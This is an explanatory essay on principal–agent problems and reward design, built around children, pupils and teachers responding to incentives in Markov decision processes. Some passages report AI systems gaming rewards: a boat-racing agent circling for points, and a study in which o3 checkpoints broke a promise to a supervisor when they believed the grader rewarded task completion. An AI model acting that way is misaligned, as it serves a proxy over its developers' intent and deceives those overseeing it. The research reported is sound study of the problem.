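# When an agent's own reward differs from its designer's objective

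## Why an agent's best choice can differ from what its designer wants

A principal–agent problem arises when one party depends on the choices of another party that has its own rewards and costs. A teacher wants a pupil to form good study habits, but the pupil is careless with homework. Parents want their child home after school, but the child goes to the park. A firm wants a consumer to make a purchase, but the consumer buys nothing. Zhang and Parkes (2008) begin with these cases in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* and ask how far added rewards can change such choices. The pupil, child and consumer may each be choosing well by their own standards, which differ from those of the teacher, parents and firm.

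Adam Smith observed in 1776 that company directors manage other people's money, so one cannot expect them to watch over it as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) quoted this passage at the head of *Theory of the Firm*. They defined an agency relationship as one in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both maximise their own utility, they argued, there is good reason to think that the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interest.

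Steven Kerr had written an early account of the problem for managers the year before, in the 1975 essay *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated in 1995. Kerr observed that society hopes professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for publications. It also hopes students will learn, but graduate schools and employers look at grades. Kerr therefore found plagiarism and essay-writing services unsurprising, calling them a "personally rational response" to the rewards. Kerr's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, Holmström (2016) found that the essay offered rather little guidance on what to do instead.

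### The terms, in words and in symbols

The designer is the party that wants the behaviour and can change the agent's incentives, information or reward. Economists call this party the "principal", and some computer scientists call it the "interested party". The agent is the person or machine that chooses the actions. The designer's objective, G, is how much the designer values each state or outcome. The agent's own reward, R, is what the agent gains from each state or action, minus its costs, before the designer adds anything. Costs include effort and boredom as well as money.

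A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. An incentive, Δ, is a reward or penalty that the designer adds to the agent's own reward, R, so that the agent plans using R + Δ. Often the designer cannot observe the objective, G, directly and bases the incentive on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a click.

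Many choices unfold in steps, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If the agent follows policy π and passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of that policy under R is

V(π, R) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

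Putting G in place of R gives the value of the same policy to the designer. The agent picks the policy with the highest V(π, R), and the cost of this to the designer is

designer's loss = V(best policy for G, G) − V(policy the agent picks, G).

The loss is never negative, and it is zero when no other choice would be better for the designer. Jensen and Meckling's "residual loss" is the monetary equivalent. It is the amount the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those best for the principal, even after both sides have spent sensibly on monitoring and guarantees.

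This assumes that the agent finds its optimal policy, but Zhang and Parkes don't require it to do so by calculation, which no ten-year-old does. Their agent need not understand its own preferences, as long as its behaviour settles over time on whatever brings it the most reward.

### A pupil, a gold star and a copied answer

Suppose a pupil can do the homework carefully, for a gain of 6 minus 5 for effort, or copy it from a friend, for a gain of 4 minus 1 for effort. Copying leaves the pupil with 3 rather than 1, but the teacher values careful work at 10 and copying at 0.

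| | Pupil's gain | Pupil's cost | R | G | R with a star worth 3 for careful work | R with a star worth 3 for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Copying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The pupil copies because copying is worth 3 to the pupil and careful work only 1, and the teacher loses 10 as a result. If the teacher offers a gold star for careful work, the pupil will work carefully when the star is worth more than 2 to them. If it is worth exactly 2, the pupil may choose either option, so Zhang and Parkes also study a stricter version of the problem, in which the incentive must make the wanted policy better for the agent than any other by a small margin. If the star is worth 3 to the pupil and giving it takes 3 from the teacher's payoff, the teacher is still 7 better off than when the pupil copies.

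A star for correct answers adds 3 to both rows, because copied answers are correct too, so copying stays ahead by 2. If careful work earns the star only 80 per cent of the time while copying always earns it, the star adds 2.4 to the first row and 3 to the second, and copying's lead grows to 2.6. Zhang and Parkes mention gold stars for "solving problems correctly" as a typical incentive, but such stars work only to the extent that the teacher can tell solving from copying.

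### A large disagreement can be harmless and a small one costly

The loss does not necessarily grow with the distance between the agent's reward and the designer's objective. Doubling every number in the pupil's columns makes careful work yield 2 and copying yield 6, so the pupil still copies and the loss stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general rule that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never affects which policies are optimal.

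The same holds for a less obvious change called potential shaping, which gives every state s a fixed number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. If Φ is bounded, the added terms cancel over an endless path except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's choices can't affect it.

Another pupil is nearly indifferent between careful work and copying. The effort of careful work subtracts 2.9 from this pupil's reward, leaving 3.1, compared with 3 for copying, so the pupil works carefully and the teacher loses nothing. If the effort subtracted 0.2 more, the pupil would copy, and the teacher's loss would jump from 0 to 10. The size of the loss also depends on how the designer values the two outcomes. If the teacher had valued copying at 9, the same switch would have caused a loss of 1.

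The distance between two reward functions can be a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows with two extreme cases. A reward function and a huge positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart, yet they rank all policies identically. If the multiple is tiny instead, it is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. *STARC* therefore removes scale and every other difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged before measuring distance. The resulting distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can come from using one reward function in place of the other.

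For a machine that is still learning, an error in the reward can even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient, the predominant method for training language models by reward. In the simplest case, it pushes an answer up in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. A mediocre answer that comes up often can therefore gain probability while an excellent but rare one barely gains, and training can stall for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy reward that scores the mediocre answer too low helps the model avoid getting stuck on it. The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt. In experiments with language models, measures of proxy quality that weigh errors by their harm usually predicted the outcome of training better than the standard measure did, though sometimes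 still weakly.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest reason is that the agent and its designer value different things. A pupil may not care about the right answer as much as the teacher does (Zhang and Parkes, 2008, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*), and a website user may get little out of sharing content there.

An agent's private costs can make its best choice differ from the one its designer wants, even when the two agree on the value of the outcomes. In the homework example, the pupil's gains rank careful work (6) above copying (4), as the teacher would, but the pupil's costs reverse that order. Holmström's basic model has the same structure. An agent's effort e helps produce a result x, and the agent receives pay s(x). The agent's utility is u(s(x)) − c(e), where u is the value of the pay to the agent and c(e) is the cost of the effort. The designer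 keeps x − s(x), which does not include c(e) except to the extent that the pay has to compensate the agent for it.

An agent with a lower discount factor gives less weight to later rewards, so impatience can lead it away from the choice its designer wants. Suppose careful work gives a pupil a reward of −5 tonight and 20 at an examination ten weeks away, while copying still gives 3 tonight. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, the pupil values the 20 at about 12 today, for a total of about 7, and does the work. With a factor of 0.8, the 20 is worth only about 2 today, and the pupil copies. Zhang and Parkes use the same discount factor for the agent and the designer, so their model does not cover differences in impatience.

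Sometimes the agent lacks the skill or information to do what the designer wants. A pupil may not know the technique a problem calls for, or a consumer may be unable to find the product. Rewards are the wrong tool for these problems, and the pupil needs instruction instead. If careful work is not among the pupil's possible actions, the loss as defined above is zero, because no policy open to the pupil would have served the teacher better. Zhang and Parkes add restrictions that other people impose, as when a pupil never gets the chance to speak in class.

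The last source of the gap is the designer's own bad choice of measure. Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted accurate payment of surgical claims and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Economists call such a measure distorted because it doesn't reward actions in proportion to their value to the designer. Noise, a separate defect, is variation in the measure that the agent's actions do not cause. Machine-learning researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a proxy in a way that fails the designer's objective. They use optimisation pressure to mean how hard and how ably the agent searches for high scores.

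Kerr also allowed that some rewarders were hypocrites who were getting the behaviour they wanted all along, whatever they said in public. A designer's loss computed from their stated aims may therefore be wrong, since those may not be their real aims.

### Three positions a designer can be in

Where the agent is a person, the designer can only add to a reward that is already there. The teacher can offer a star but cannot change how much the pupil values a quiet evening. The incentive must also be large enough for the scale of R, even though that scale did not affect the pupil's original choice: if all the pupil's rewards and costs double, the star has to be worth more than 4. Zhang and Parkes illustrate the importance of scale with a five-dollar discount on a car. In their model, the designer has a limited budget, is not allowed to punish, and usually does not know R, so the designer has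 to try an incentive, watch what the agent does, and revise the guess about R.

They also assume that R doesn't change when the incentive is added, which is a substantial assumption about people. If a payment lowers the agent's own motivation, an effect known as crowding out, then R falls as Δ rises and the sum may not change as planned. Designers can also change incentives without payment. In Kerr's example, a parent tells a daughter, before she cuts her birthday cake, that her brother will choose the first piece, which gives her a reason to cut evenly.

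The designer of a classical learning machine writes its whole reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. It starts with no preferences of its own that the designer's reward would have to outweigh. Sutton and Barto therefore argue, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, that the reward must be chosen so that an agent maximising it also achieves what the designer wants. They would reward a chess program only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

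In principle, the designer can remove the loss by setting R equal to G. This is nearly possible for chess, since a win is easy to specify. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that it is impossible for most tasks, for the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The drafters cannot think of every circumstance, they cannot describe or verify some of the things that matter, and planning more thoroughly costs money. A reward can be incomplete in the same way. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program kept circling around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that when the written reward differs from what the designer values,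 the designer faces the same kind of conflict of interest as with a human agent.

Developers write the reward used to train a language model, but the reward only shapes the model, and the aims it learns may differ from that reward. In an older example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied another possibility, that a model may learn to do whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers, so test scores cannot distinguish the two.

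To separate the effect of what the grader rewards from that of what the developer wants, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training and further trained two copies of each, using a different set of invented documents for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version of o3 saved late in training, the copy whose documents described a task-rewarding grader broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 per cent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

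The comparison between copies is strong evidence that the late version chose as it did because of what the grader supposedly wanted. The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the result does not show how often a finished product would do the same. The strength of the trend also varied across the coding tests.

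## Parents who pay a child to come straight home

The pupil in the homework example made a single choice, but a child walking home from school makes several, and an incentive offered at one point can change what he does at another. Zhang and Parkes used such a walk to develop their theory of incentives. After school the child goes to the park and stays there, while his parents want him to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. They can offer him more television or money for a snack, but he chooses the route. Zhang and Parkes call the parents' problem policy teaching. The parents look for incentives within their budget that lead the child, who still does what suits him best, to behave as well as possible from their point of view.

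### The walk in numbers

In the simulations, school and home are in opposite corners of a small grid, the park is on one of the shortest routes between them, and every other square is road. The squares are the states of a Markov decision process, and at each step the child can move in any compass direction or stay put. The child's reward, R, gives each square a number that reflects his liking for the park and home and his dislike of the road. The parents' objective, G, gives the same squares different numbers.

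Four places are enough to show how payments work: school, park, road and home. From school the child moves to either the park or the road, and from there he can stay or go home, where the walk ends. Every move succeeds. For the child, each step in the park is worth 1, each step on the road 0, and reaching home 1.5, counted once. For the parents, each step he spends in the park is worth −1, each step on the road 0, and his reaching home 3, also counted once. The values for park and home are the midpoints of the ranges Zhang and Parkes drew theirs from, and the discount factor of 0.7 is also theirs.

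Staying in the park is then worth 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … = 2.33 to the child. Going home by way of the park is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.49 × 1.5 = 1.44, and going home by road is worth 0.49 × 1.5 = 0.74. So he stays in the park, which is worth −2.33 to his parents.

The parents can attach an incentive, Δ, to any place. They may not punish, so no payment is negative. The expected discounted total the child collects may not exceed their budget. The budget counts only payments on the route he takes, so an offer he never takes up is free. The table shows what each plan is worth to the child under three offers.

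| Plan | Worth to parents | Worth to child, unpaid | 2.1 at home | 1.05 per step on the road | Both payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the park | −2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Park, then home | 0.77 | 1.44 | 2.46 | 1.44 | 2.46 |
| Road, then home | 1.47 | 0.74 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 2.50 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

If the parents pay 2.1 at home, the child comes home, but he goes through the park. Any payment above 1.83 would have the same effect, at a discounted cost of about 0.9. No payment at home, however large, keeps him out of the park, because both routes get him home equally soon and earn him the same money, so the park route is always worth 0.7 more to him.

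To keep him out of the park, the parents have to make the road more attractive, which takes a payment of just over 1 per step. If they pay only for the road, he stands there all afternoon and collects 2.45, more than the 1.76 that both payments together would have cost them. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal, so it could never cause this loitering, but it could never get him out of the park either. The parents need both payments, and can spend as little as about 1.6 on them.

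A cleverer payment scheme would not cost the parents less. Since no payment is negative, the child can always keep to his old plan and get at least 2.33. Any plan his parents want him to follow instead must bring him that much, so they have to pay him the difference, which is 2.33 − 1.44 for the route through the park and 2.33 − 0.74 for the road. This leaves him no better off than he was before.

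The road costs the parents 0.7 more than the route through the park and gains them 0.7 more. If they subtract the payments from their own payoff, both plans come to −0.13, far better than the −2.33 they get by doing nothing. With a budget of 1.2, they can afford only the route through the park. Zhang and Parkes set the budgets in their simulations so that the parents could usually get the child home after a stop in the park but rarely without one.

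Oddly, the afternoon in this example never ends. A child with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the park at 10 from the moment he arrives, and the payment at home would have to exceed 8.5. So a more patient child is harder to get home, which is the reverse of the homework case, where patience favoured the careful work. It may be better to read the discount factor of 0.7 as a 30 per cent chance, at every step, that dusk or rain ends the outing.

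### Pricing one plan is easy, finding the best one is hard

Suppose the parents have decided on the road. Once they fix this policy, the value of each place is a weighted sum of the rewards and payments along the way. The child prefers the policy if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, one for each departure he might consider. Let y be the payment per step on the road and x the payment at home. Choosing the road over the park requires y ≥ 1, and stepping home rather than waiting on the road requires 0.3 × (1.5 + x) ≥ y. Minimising the cost, 0.7y + 0.49x, subject to these inequalities is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. The solution is y = 1 and x = 1.83, plus a small margin so that the child isn't indifferent.

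In a companion workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes solved this version of the problem, in which the designer names one policy in advance. They also found policies that payments attached to places cannot make uniquely optimal. If an agent can stay or move between two places, the policy "stay wherever you are" is optimal only when both places are worth the same, and then moving is just as good. Attaching payments to actions solves this, because the designer can pay the agent for staying.

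Usually, though, parents don't know in advance which policy to name. Many would please them, but they can afford only some. With 20 squares and five actions there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies, and Zhang and Parkes proved that no fast method works in general unless one also exists for the knapsack problem. In that problem, a hiker chooses among items of various weights and values to maximize the total value in a bag of limited capacity. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast exact method for it would give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

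The proof recasts the knapsack problem as a walk on which the child passes the items one by one and can take or leave each. Taking an item reduces his reward by its weight and gives the parents its value. The construction scales these numbers up at each step to cancel the discounting. The child takes an item only if the parents pay him its weight, and their budget equals the capacity of the bag. Anyone who could always find the best payments within the parents' budget could therefore solve any knapsack problem.

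The parents can't judge a payment without knowing what else the money could have bought. Suppose they have 10 to spend on chores. The child must be paid 6 to do one chore, which is worth 9 to his parents, and 5 to do each of two others, which are worth 7 each. The first chore gives the most value for the money, but paying for it leaves only 4, which isn't enough for either of the others. Paying for the other two instead uses the whole budget and gives the parents 14 in value.

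Zhang and Parkes found exact answers with a mixed integer program, a linear program with added yes-or-no variables, here one for each action in each square. On a desktop computer of the time, problems with 16 squares took about 20 seconds and those with 20 took 4 to 7 minutes. The time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of squares, so a faster computer would make only slightly larger problems practical.

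An NP-hard problem can still have a fast method that comes close to the best solution. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) found such methods for two kinds of problem. In the first, decisions branch like a tree, so each state can be reached from only one other, as when a factory's choice of raw materials limits what it can make later. If the designer can exceed the budget by a small fraction α, their algorithm does at least as well as the best plan within the original budget. The computation time grows as α shrinks, but only polynomially.

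Their other algorithm covers problems without randomness that have a fixed number of steps, which includes the small walk if the afternoon has a set length. The algorithm rounds rewards to multiples of a small number ε. With H steps, it comes within Hε of the best result and needs at most Hε of extra budget. It is exact if all rewards are already multiples of ε.

One of their examples resembles the child's walk home. An agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the designer, while the designer's favourite is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the designer. Getting the agent to switch to the designer's favourite would take 2 units of extra reward, but the designer has only 1. The designer does best by using that unit to move the agent to a compromise path, worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the designer.

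Unlike Zhang and Parkes, Ben-Porat and colleagues count every bonus on offer against the budget, whether or not the agent collects it. If chance sends the agent to one of a hundred places and each has a bonus of 1, the total is 100, though the designer will pay out only 1. This way of counting suits a shop that must print its coupons beforehand better than it suits parents. Ben-Porat and colleagues say their methods also work when only the money paid out counts.

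### Working out what the park is worth

So far we have assumed that the parents know R, but in practice they have only seen the child go to the park. Zhang and Parkes doubt that asking him would help, because few people can put a number on each stretch of road, and parents who can't make the child come home probably can't make him fill in a questionnaire either. The parents can instead learn from how he responds to offers. This approach extends inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers rewards from observed behaviour. Observation alone is not enough here because it doesn't reveal the scale of R.

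To run the loop in the small example, let p be what each step in the park is worth to the child and h what each step at home is worth. The parents still know that the road is worth 0. They don't know that p is 1 and h is 1.5, but they know that he stays in the park when they don't pay him, so p ÷ 0.3, the value of staying there forever, must be at least h.

The parents guess p = 0.6 and h = 1.5. If that were right, any payment above 0.5 at home would bring the child back, so they offer 0.6. He stays in the park. They now know that p ÷ 0.3 is at least h + 0.6, which rules out their guess and many others. Next they try p = 0.9 and h = 1.4, which requires a payment above 1.6, and offer 1.7. He still stays. Their third guess is p = 1.1 and h = 1.6, so they offer 2.1, and he comes home by way of the park.

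The parents now know that the payment the child needs lies between 1.7 and 2.1. They still don't know p or h, and their last guess was wrong on both, but they don't need either value to set the payment. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the parents record the best result so far, then look for a reward function that fits everything they have seen and would allow a better result within the budget. If one exists, they test it with another offer. Otherwise they stop, because no child who fits the evidence could be induced within the budget to do better by more than a small tolerance set beforehand.

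The loop must end, because each failed offer rules out the guess and a small cube of similar rewards, and only a limited number of cubes fit into the range of possible rewards. This guarantee is weak because the cubes are tiny. Zhang and Parkes proved a much stronger guarantee for the easier task of inducing one named policy. If each guess is the centre of mass of the remaining possibilities, each failed offer removes at least 1/e of them, or about 37 per cent. With 16 squares and the settings of the walk-home simulations, that still allows about 260 rounds.

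The simulations needed far fewer rounds. Zhang and Parkes compared four ways of choosing the next guess and offer, on ten random neighbourhoods of each size, with up to 16 squares. The best averaged under 7 rounds at every size. It chose a guess well inside the range of remaining possibilities, and an offer that would work by a wide margin if the guess were right, so a failed offer ruled out many possibilities. In their simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way, a similar rule took around 10 rounds with up to 100 states.

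The child was simulated, had a fixed R and always found his best route at once, so these figures measure how many rounds the method needs. With a real child, each round would last until his behaviour settled under the new offer, and seven rounds might take most of a school term.

### A child who makes mistakes, or holds out for more

Zhang and Parkes list seven assumptions and admit that three are hard to satisfy: that the child plans perfectly, that his reward stays the same, and that he doesn't think about how his behaviour today affects tomorrow's offer. They argue that mild violations pose no major problem, but that depends on how close the payment is to the point where the child changes his mind. Suppose the parents pay 1.84 at home, which is just enough to bring him back. If home is worth 1.48 to the child on some days instead of 1.5, he stays in the park on those days, and the outcome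 for the parents drops from 0.77 to −2.33.

The parents can also misread the child's behaviour. If he comes home early one afternoon because he is bored, and they take this for his settled response to a payment of 0.6, they will rule out the true R for good. His later behaviour will contradict that conclusion until no reward function fits, and the loop will then stop with whatever it has. Zhang and Parkes assume that the parents see a settled policy, so they would be wise to wait a few weeks before drawing conclusions.

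Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) address the problem of thin margins in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*. In one of their grids, an agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the designer can place a reward of at most 1 on the way to the lesser goal. If the designer places the full reward, both routes are worth 3 to the agent. Standard methods assume that the agent breaks such a tie in the designer's favour, so they give a payoff of 1 for the designer. If the agent takes the other route, the designer gets 0 and has no reward left to break the tie.

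Their remedy is to look for payments that stay optimal when every payment shifts a little in any direction. Such payments work despite ties, and they also work when the agent misjudges what a payment is worth, as long as the total error stays below the margin. On the small walk, raising the payment at home from 1.84 to 2.1 costs the parents 0.13 more in discounted terms, and the child can then undervalue the money by as much as 0.26 and still come home. Such payments are sure to exist when the designer can reach the best result without spending the whole budget, so a designer who plans to spend all of it has the least protection.

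Wu and colleagues also considered an agent who chooses worse actions with a probability that shrinks as they become more costly. The number τ says how erratic the agent is, with 0 for a perfect planner. If b is the gap between the agent's best and next-best plans, and |A| the number of actions, the designer still gets at least this share of the payoff from a perfect planner:

1 − 2τ log|A| ÷ (b(1 − γ)).

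The formula applies when the designer's rewards are never negative. Doubling the gap b halves the possible loss. The guarantee is fairly weak, however. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.7, a guarantee of 90 per cent requires τ to be less than a hundredth of b. Wu and colleagues found that their payments were more robust than the standard ones in all their numerical tests, so the worst case may be too pessimistic.

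The child could also bargain. In the three rounds above, each refusal brought him a better offer. If he had noticed this, he would have had a reason to refuse 2.1 as well, because his parents' budget of 1.2 would have let them offer as much as 2.45. A child who thinks ahead may therefore act as if he likes the park more than he does.

Zhang and Parkes found that a simple rule can still teach such a child the wanted behaviour, if the budget allows it and the child is patient enough. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes explain why patience helps the designer who wants one particular behaviour from an agent that prefers any of the offers to no offer. If the agent holds out too long, the designer may give up and stop making offers. A patient agent cares about losing all those future payments, so it eventually does what the designer wants. The result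 concerns whether the child comes home, and he may still have bargained for a higher payment.

The parents must also see what the child does, whereas economists who study employment usually assume that the worker's effort is hidden. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to designers who see only part of the behaviour, and to those who care about only part of it. That would suit parents who can check when the child gets home but not which way he came.

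All this work assumes that a payment simply adds to R. Where a payment crowds out the child's own motivation, the reward inferred from the response to one offer poorly predicts the response to the next.

### More than one child

Suppose the child has a sister who finds the park dull and walks straight home anyway. The cheapest plan pays him and gives her nothing, so she would rather have his offer. In *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues describe the same problem in a language class, where some students enjoy speaking, some prefer reading and some like neither. A teacher who wants them all to work hardest on their weakest skill would need to offer them different credits. They call a set of offers envy-free if no student would rather have someone else's.

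If the designer may punish, it can easily solve the problem by giving everyone the same large penalty for departing from the target policy. In the small walk, a fine of just over 1 for each step in the park would send both children straight home, and neither would ever pay it. The parents would spend nothing, so the ban on punishments looks expensive. But the boy would bear the whole cost of the change, ending up with 0.74 instead of the 2.33 he had before, whereas payments would leave him at least as well off as he was.

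Fair offers may not exist when only bonuses are allowed. Gan and colleagues prove this with two agents who have identical rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Each agent is equally likely to start in either of two places. In one, the agent can repeat the wanted action forever and collect a bonus x each time. In the other, the wanted action ends the task and earns a single bonus y. From either place, the unwanted action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the other.

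- The patient agent values the repeated bonus at 10x, so keeping this agent from leaving the place with the single bonus requires y to be more than 9x + 1.
- The impatient agent values the repeated bonus at only 2x, so keeping this agent from leaving the place with the repeated bonus requires y to be less than 4x − 2.
- To prevent envy, the patient agent's x must be at least as large as the impatient agent's, and the impatient agent's y at least as large as the patient agent's.

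Together, these conditions force the patient agent's x below zero, which would make it a penalty. If all agents have the same discount factor, one set of bonuses for everyone can always work, though it may be costly. When only bonuses are allowed, the worst-case cost of fairness grows in proportion to the number of agents, much as a household might have to pay all five children to change the habits of one. Gan and colleagues measure cost by the size of the changes to the rewards, not by the money paid, so even a fine that nobody pays has a cost.

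Sometimes the designer cares about what several agents do together. Wei, Han and Fu (2026) give an example with two agents in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*. The designer gains 5 if only one agent goes where the designer wants and 6 if both do. Getting the first agent to go there costs 1, and getting the second to go costs 2. The best plan is to pay only the first, for a net gain of 4. Paying both, or only the second, gives a net gain of 3.

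A computer that searches by small adjustments can get stuck at any of these plans, or at paying nobody. Paying a little less loses an agent, and paying a little more wastes money, so every small change seems to make the result worse. Wei and colleagues prove that their method settles at such a point, which may not be the best one. In their test with two simulated robots, the designer's final score, after subtracting a charge for the payments, was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the policies the search started from. The method makes large problems manageable, but a designer who runs it only once has little idea how good the answer is.

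### A child who is wrong about the world

The child may also want what his parents think he wants but be wrong about where his actions lead. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) studied a designer who knows the true chances of moving between states and an agent who plans with different ones. The agent has costs for its actions, and the designer offers a contract, a payment that depends on the next state. The designer works backwards from the last step. For each action, a linear program finds the cheapest payments that make the action look best to the agent, given its beliefs. The designer then picks the action with the highest value after payment and moves to the previous step. The designer can solve each step separately because no budget links them.

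The payments must be enough to motivate the agent given what he believes, but what the designer pays on average depends on the true chances. The designer can therefore save money by rewarding outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are. Suppose that whenever the child leaves the park for home, he believes he has an 80 per cent chance of arriving before four o'clock, but the true chance is 20 per cent. A prize of 2.3 for being home before four is worth 1.84 to him, which is just enough to get him to leave the park. It costs his parents an average of 0.46 each time, whereas a payment for coming home that didn't exploit his mistake would cost 1.84.

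Yılmaz and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with five states, three actions and three steps, averaged over 20 random cases. The designer promised the mistaken agent more, but paid it less, than an agent who shared the designer's beliefs. The mistaken agent expected more than it got, and the designer did better than with a well-informed agent. They present this as a result about contract design, but it also describes a way to take advantage of people. It works only as long as the mistake lasts, and the agent in their model never learns from disappointment, as a child who missed the prize four days out of five would.

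The designer may not know at first what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues had the designer start with about 300 candidate beliefs, offer contracts, and give more weight to the candidates that best predicted the agent's choices. The designer could learn only from those choices, because the true probabilities determined where each one led. Over 200 three-step episodes, the designer converged on the agent's actual beliefs if they were among the candidates. With one step per episode, this sometimes failed because the agent rarely visited some states. When the true beliefs were not among the candidates, the designer never settled on one, and small errors about the agent's beliefs could change the payments noticeably.

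Zhang and Parkes assume that the child's beliefs are correct and infer his reward, whereas Yılmaz and colleagues take his costs as known and infer his beliefs. Real parents know neither his costs nor his beliefs. If a boy stays in the park, they can't tell by watching him whether he loves it or thinks that there is a fierce dog on the road. If he is afraid of the dog, they could pay him to overcome his fear, but it would be cheaper to tell him that the dog has moved away.

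### Changing the walk instead of paying for it

Zhang and Parkes treat payment as one of several tools for what they call environment design, in which the designer influences an agent by making limited changes to its surroundings. A designer can also replace a wall with a door or move the links on a web page. In the small walk, a school bus that drives past the park would leave the child only the plan worth 0.74 to him and 1.47 to his parents, and they would not have to pay him. Zhang, Chen and Parkes showed that the loop of guessing, changing and observing also works for such changes if the designer knows how the agent makes decisions and what each change will do. The effect of a bus is harder to predict than that of pocket money, because the bus may be late or the child may get off early.

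Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) argue in *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* that payments of the kind Zhang and colleagues had studied cannot produce certain behaviours. Their example is a child learning to ride a bicycle. A promise of sweets makes the child try harder but doesn't teach balance. Safety wheels help because they change what happens when the child leans, and the parent can raise them bit by bit.

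In their model, the learner updates its policy repeatedly. Between updates, the teacher makes small changes to the probabilities of moving between states, but not to the rewards. The learner treats each version of the world as permanent. The teacher's penalty measures how far the learner's actual behaviour in the altered world differs from the wanted behaviour in the original one. The teacher's help therefore adds to the penalty for as long as it lasts, so the teacher gains by withdrawing it once the learner can manage without it.

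In Zhang and Parkes's model of policy teaching, the parents have to keep paying, because the child goes back to the park as soon as the money stops.

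## Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores

Parents can see whether a child has come home, so they can pay for exactly that. A school authority that wants pupils to learn can't sit in on every lesson, but it does have test scores. A teacher can raise those scores in several ways, some of which do pupils little good.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses an existing dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores to introduce a model of agents with more than one task. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover. Under certain assumptions, the model's results support the opponents' view.

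### Why a flat salary can be best

A teacher in this model divides time between teaching basic skills, which the test measures, and teaching thinking and writing, which it doesn't. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Suppose a teacher is happiest working 40 hours a week. On a flat salary, the teacher works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the school can ask for 20 of each.

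If the school now pays a bonus for test results, every hour that the teacher moves from essays to drill raises the teacher's pay without adding work. The teacher will therefore stop teaching essays altogether, however small the bonus. The teacher may well work longer than before and add a few hours of drill, but if pupils need both kinds of teaching, drill without essays isn't worthwhile.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved the result for a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the qualities the owner can't measure, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This result was new because it holds even when the builder doesn't mind risk. Earlier models had explained weak incentives mainly by the agent's dislike of income that depends on luck.

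Few teachers are really indifferent between drill and essays, and Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula for the best bonus on the tested activity:

b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

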